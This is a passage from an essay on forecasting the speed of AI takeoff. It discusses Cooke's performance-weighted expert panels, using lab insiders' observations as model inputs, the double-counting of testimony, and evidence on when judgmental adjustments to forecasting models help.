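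The second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can avoid misses by giving enormous ones. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight and usually gives no weight to anyone below a cut-off for statistical accuracy. Within a typical panel, statistical accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude and informativeness varies much less, so an expert who is often wrong can't make up for it by giving narrow ranges.

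Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies from after 2006, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three quarters of the experts failed a standard test of statistical accuracy. Cooke and colleagues also found that differences between experts were too large to be luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times to create imaginary experts. If real experts differed only by chance, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

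The researchers calculated the weights from 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, and in 42 of 49 in the later, larger set. Performance weights gave much narrower ranges but were slightly less statistically accurate. Cooke co-wrote both papers, so he was assessing his own method.

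Other researchers have found weaker evidence for performance weights. Robert Clemen tested 14 earlier studies by removing one question at a time and predicting it from the others. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

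Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. Suppose a coin lands heads five times in ten tosses, and two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%. They deserve equal weight, but if we remove one tail, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the combined forecast gives only a 32% chance to the tail we removed. Whichever toss we remove, the test favours the expert who did worse on it. This objection is convincing, and it leaves Cooke's own results as the best evidence available.

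Nobody seems to have run a Cooke-style panel on takeoff, but a lab could make one possible. It would need questions that bear on takeoff, have clear answers within months and are new to everybody on the panel, including its own staff. Three examples:

1. By what factor will the compute needed to match the lab's best model of a year ago fall over the next six months?
2. Of the next 20 changes that improve a small model, how many will also improve a model 100 times as large?
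3. How many days will the median experiment wait for chips next quarter?

Modellers could answer the same questions, and some of their simulations already produce an answer to the first. The lab could give the results to an outside analyst who would publish only the scores, so rivals would learn little. Insiders who scored well on the second question would deserve more attention when they say whether small experiments can replace large ones.

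Three questions would be too few to test a forecaster's calibration. An overconfident forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time has a one in eight chance of getting all three right, but about a one in a thousand chance of getting ten right. The 33 studies used between seven and 17 questions each, and even with that many, the weights could be unstable. In one study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 questions, the researchers recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and seven of them received all of the weight in some sets and none in others. On a takeoff panel, a similar swing could change the forecast from six months to ten years.

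The method also takes work, because Cooke and colleagues recommend interviewing experts one at a time or in a supervised meeting. They advise against mailing a questionnaire to a large group and hoping enough people reply. The Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity were closer to the questionnaire.

Even a long test can't show that someone who forecasts these questions well can also forecast the speed of progress after full automation. A high score is still a reason to trust what someone says about present bottlenecks. If someone scores poorly, that is a reason to ignore any narrow range they give for takeoff speed, because a person who is overconfident about next quarter is unlikely to be well calibrated about something less familiar.

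### Putting insider estimates inside the model

The methods so far treat the insider's answer and the model's as competing estimates of takeoff speed. A forecaster can instead ask insiders only about what they have seen and use their answers as inputs to the model, which then calculates the speed.

Psychologists have good evidence that it often makes sense to have people supply observations and let a formula combine them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with mechanical ones, made by a formula or a fixed rule. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally good. The advantage didn't depend much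 on the experts' training or experience.

Suppose that AI makes a lab's staff four times as effective. Under Greenblatt's formula, AI progress becomes 1.76 times as fast if labour can readily replace compute, and 1.47 times as fast if it is a poor substitute. An insider who has run hundreds of experiments might know how often a small one gave the same answer as a large one, and so might reasonably put 70% on labour being a poor substitute, even though they have no special ability to judge the final numbers directly. The weighted average is then about 1.56, and an outsider can see exactly how much the insider's judgement changed the result.

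Combining insider judgement with a model can count the same testimony twice. A modeller might set today's productivity gain from a staff survey, run the model, and then average its output with the staff's own forecast. The two will probably agree, which will look like independent confirmation. This could happen with several existing models. Cunningham and colleagues used reports from Anthropic's engineers to estimate today's feedback, and the *AI 2027* takeoff supplement based its speed-ups partly on surveys of lab researchers.

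Under Bates and Granger's formula, a small overlap between the insiders' forecast and the model can be enough to reduce the insiders' weight to zero. In the invented example, the insiders' errors are twice as large as the model's. If the model takes an input from the same insiders, a quarter of any insider error passes through to its output, and its other errors are unrelated, then the correlation between the two sources' errors is 0.5. At that correlation, the insiders' forecast should get no weight of its own, because the model already contains everything useful in it.

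A modeller can check whether insiders' views are being counted twice by replacing every input that came from insiders with a value from another source, such as METR's experiments, and rerunning the model. If the output barely changes, the insiders' forecast is still mostly separate evidence. If it changes a lot, the forecaster should use the insiders' views either as model inputs or as a separate forecast, but not both.

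Using insiders only for inputs also has a drawback, because a model leaves out anything its builder didn't think of. An insider may know that a new training method is about to remove a bottleneck, or that a company plans to stop using its best models for research after an accident. The modeller can include such information only by rebuilding the equations or adjusting the output.

### Which adjustments help

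Business forecasters routinely adjust the output of models, and they soon find out whether they were right. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) analysed more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies where staff could change forecasts made by software. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

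Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that adjustments in those three companies reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. The reduction would have been more than 20 points if staff had been allowed only to lower forecasts. They think people make large changes only when they have solid information, whereas many small changes are tinkering. They attribute the bad upward changes to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage.

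Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) had already analysed much of the same data in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, where they counted how often staff at the three companies moved a forecast in the right direction.

| Adjustment | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Upwards | 55% | 74% |
| Downwards | 63% | 79% |

A small upward change was therefore not much better than a coin flip, even at predicting the direction.

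At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin had assumed that a forecast meant the most likely level of sales, but the retailer's staff often gave a level that sales would rarely exceed, so that shops wouldn't run out of stock. This difference in meaning made them look like poor forecasters. Lab staff and modellers who use "uplift" in different senses can similarly appear to disagree when they don't, and changing the weights on their estimates won't fix that.

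Adjusting models has also worked fairly well in economic forecasting. The Boston Fed's *Man vs. Model?* (1990) compared three unadjusted models with four prominent forecasters who adjusted theirs. The adjusted forecasts were more accurate overall, with important exceptions. In comparisons of adjusted and unadjusted forecasts from the same models, the adjustments helped more often than not.

Lifland's December 2025 adjustment to his takeoff model has some features of a useful adjustment. It was large, adding 17 percentage points to the chance of superintelligence within three years of an automated coder, and he gave specific reasons for it. An adjustment of only two or three points because the output "feels" low is probably not worth making.

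The warning about upward adjustments is harder to apply to takeoff speed. Sales staff had a known reason to hope for high numbers, but it isn't clear whether forecasters who fear a faster takeoff have a similar reason to hope for one. Outsiders' forecasts of AI over the past few years have mostly been too slow, so a rule against raising a model's predicted speed would have made many of them worse. Forecasters would do better to record each adjustment and the reason for it, do the same for forecasts that resolve within months, and use the results to learn which way their adjustments tend to err.

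### How far these results carry over

All these business and clinical studies covered many forecasts whose outcomes became known. Blattberg and Hoch's managers saw how each season's products sold, and Fildes and colleagues had tens of thousands of outcomes. Takeoff will happen at most once, so we can't use the 16% improvement from mixing model and manager, or the 10% advantage of formulas over clinicians, to estimate how well the same methods would forecast it.

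When there is little precedent, insiders have an advantage over models only on matters that they have observed and the model omits. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* notes that models predict poorly when uncertainty is high or historical data are scarce, and that managers can then add information the model lacks. Both conditions hold for takeoff, but the lack of past cases weakens an insider's intuition too.

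Cooke's method is the closest precedent because people use it for questions whose answers they can't observe. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers rarely get to check the main forecasts in these studies, so nearly all the validation comes from the calibration questions. Experts on ice sheets work with physical laws that will still hold in 2100, whereas AI researchers have no guarantee that the relationship between labour, compute and progress will stay the same once the labour is no longer human.

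The arithmetic for combining forecasts is the same for superintelligence as for airline passenger numbers. The practical lessons about defining the quantity, asking for ranges and recording reasons also apply when there is no precedent.

Forecasters can also create some precedent by having lab staff and modellers predict the pace of AI progress every quarter. After two or three years, their errors would give a first, rough estimate of σ₁, σ₂ and ρ for the present speed-up. For takeoff itself, both groups could forecast each stage separately, starting with the time from an automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher. The result of the first stage would show whose forecast of the next one deserved more weight. However, the *AI 2027* takeoff supplement gives a median of less than four months for the first stage and an equally short one for the next, so forecasters would have very little time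 to use what they had learned.
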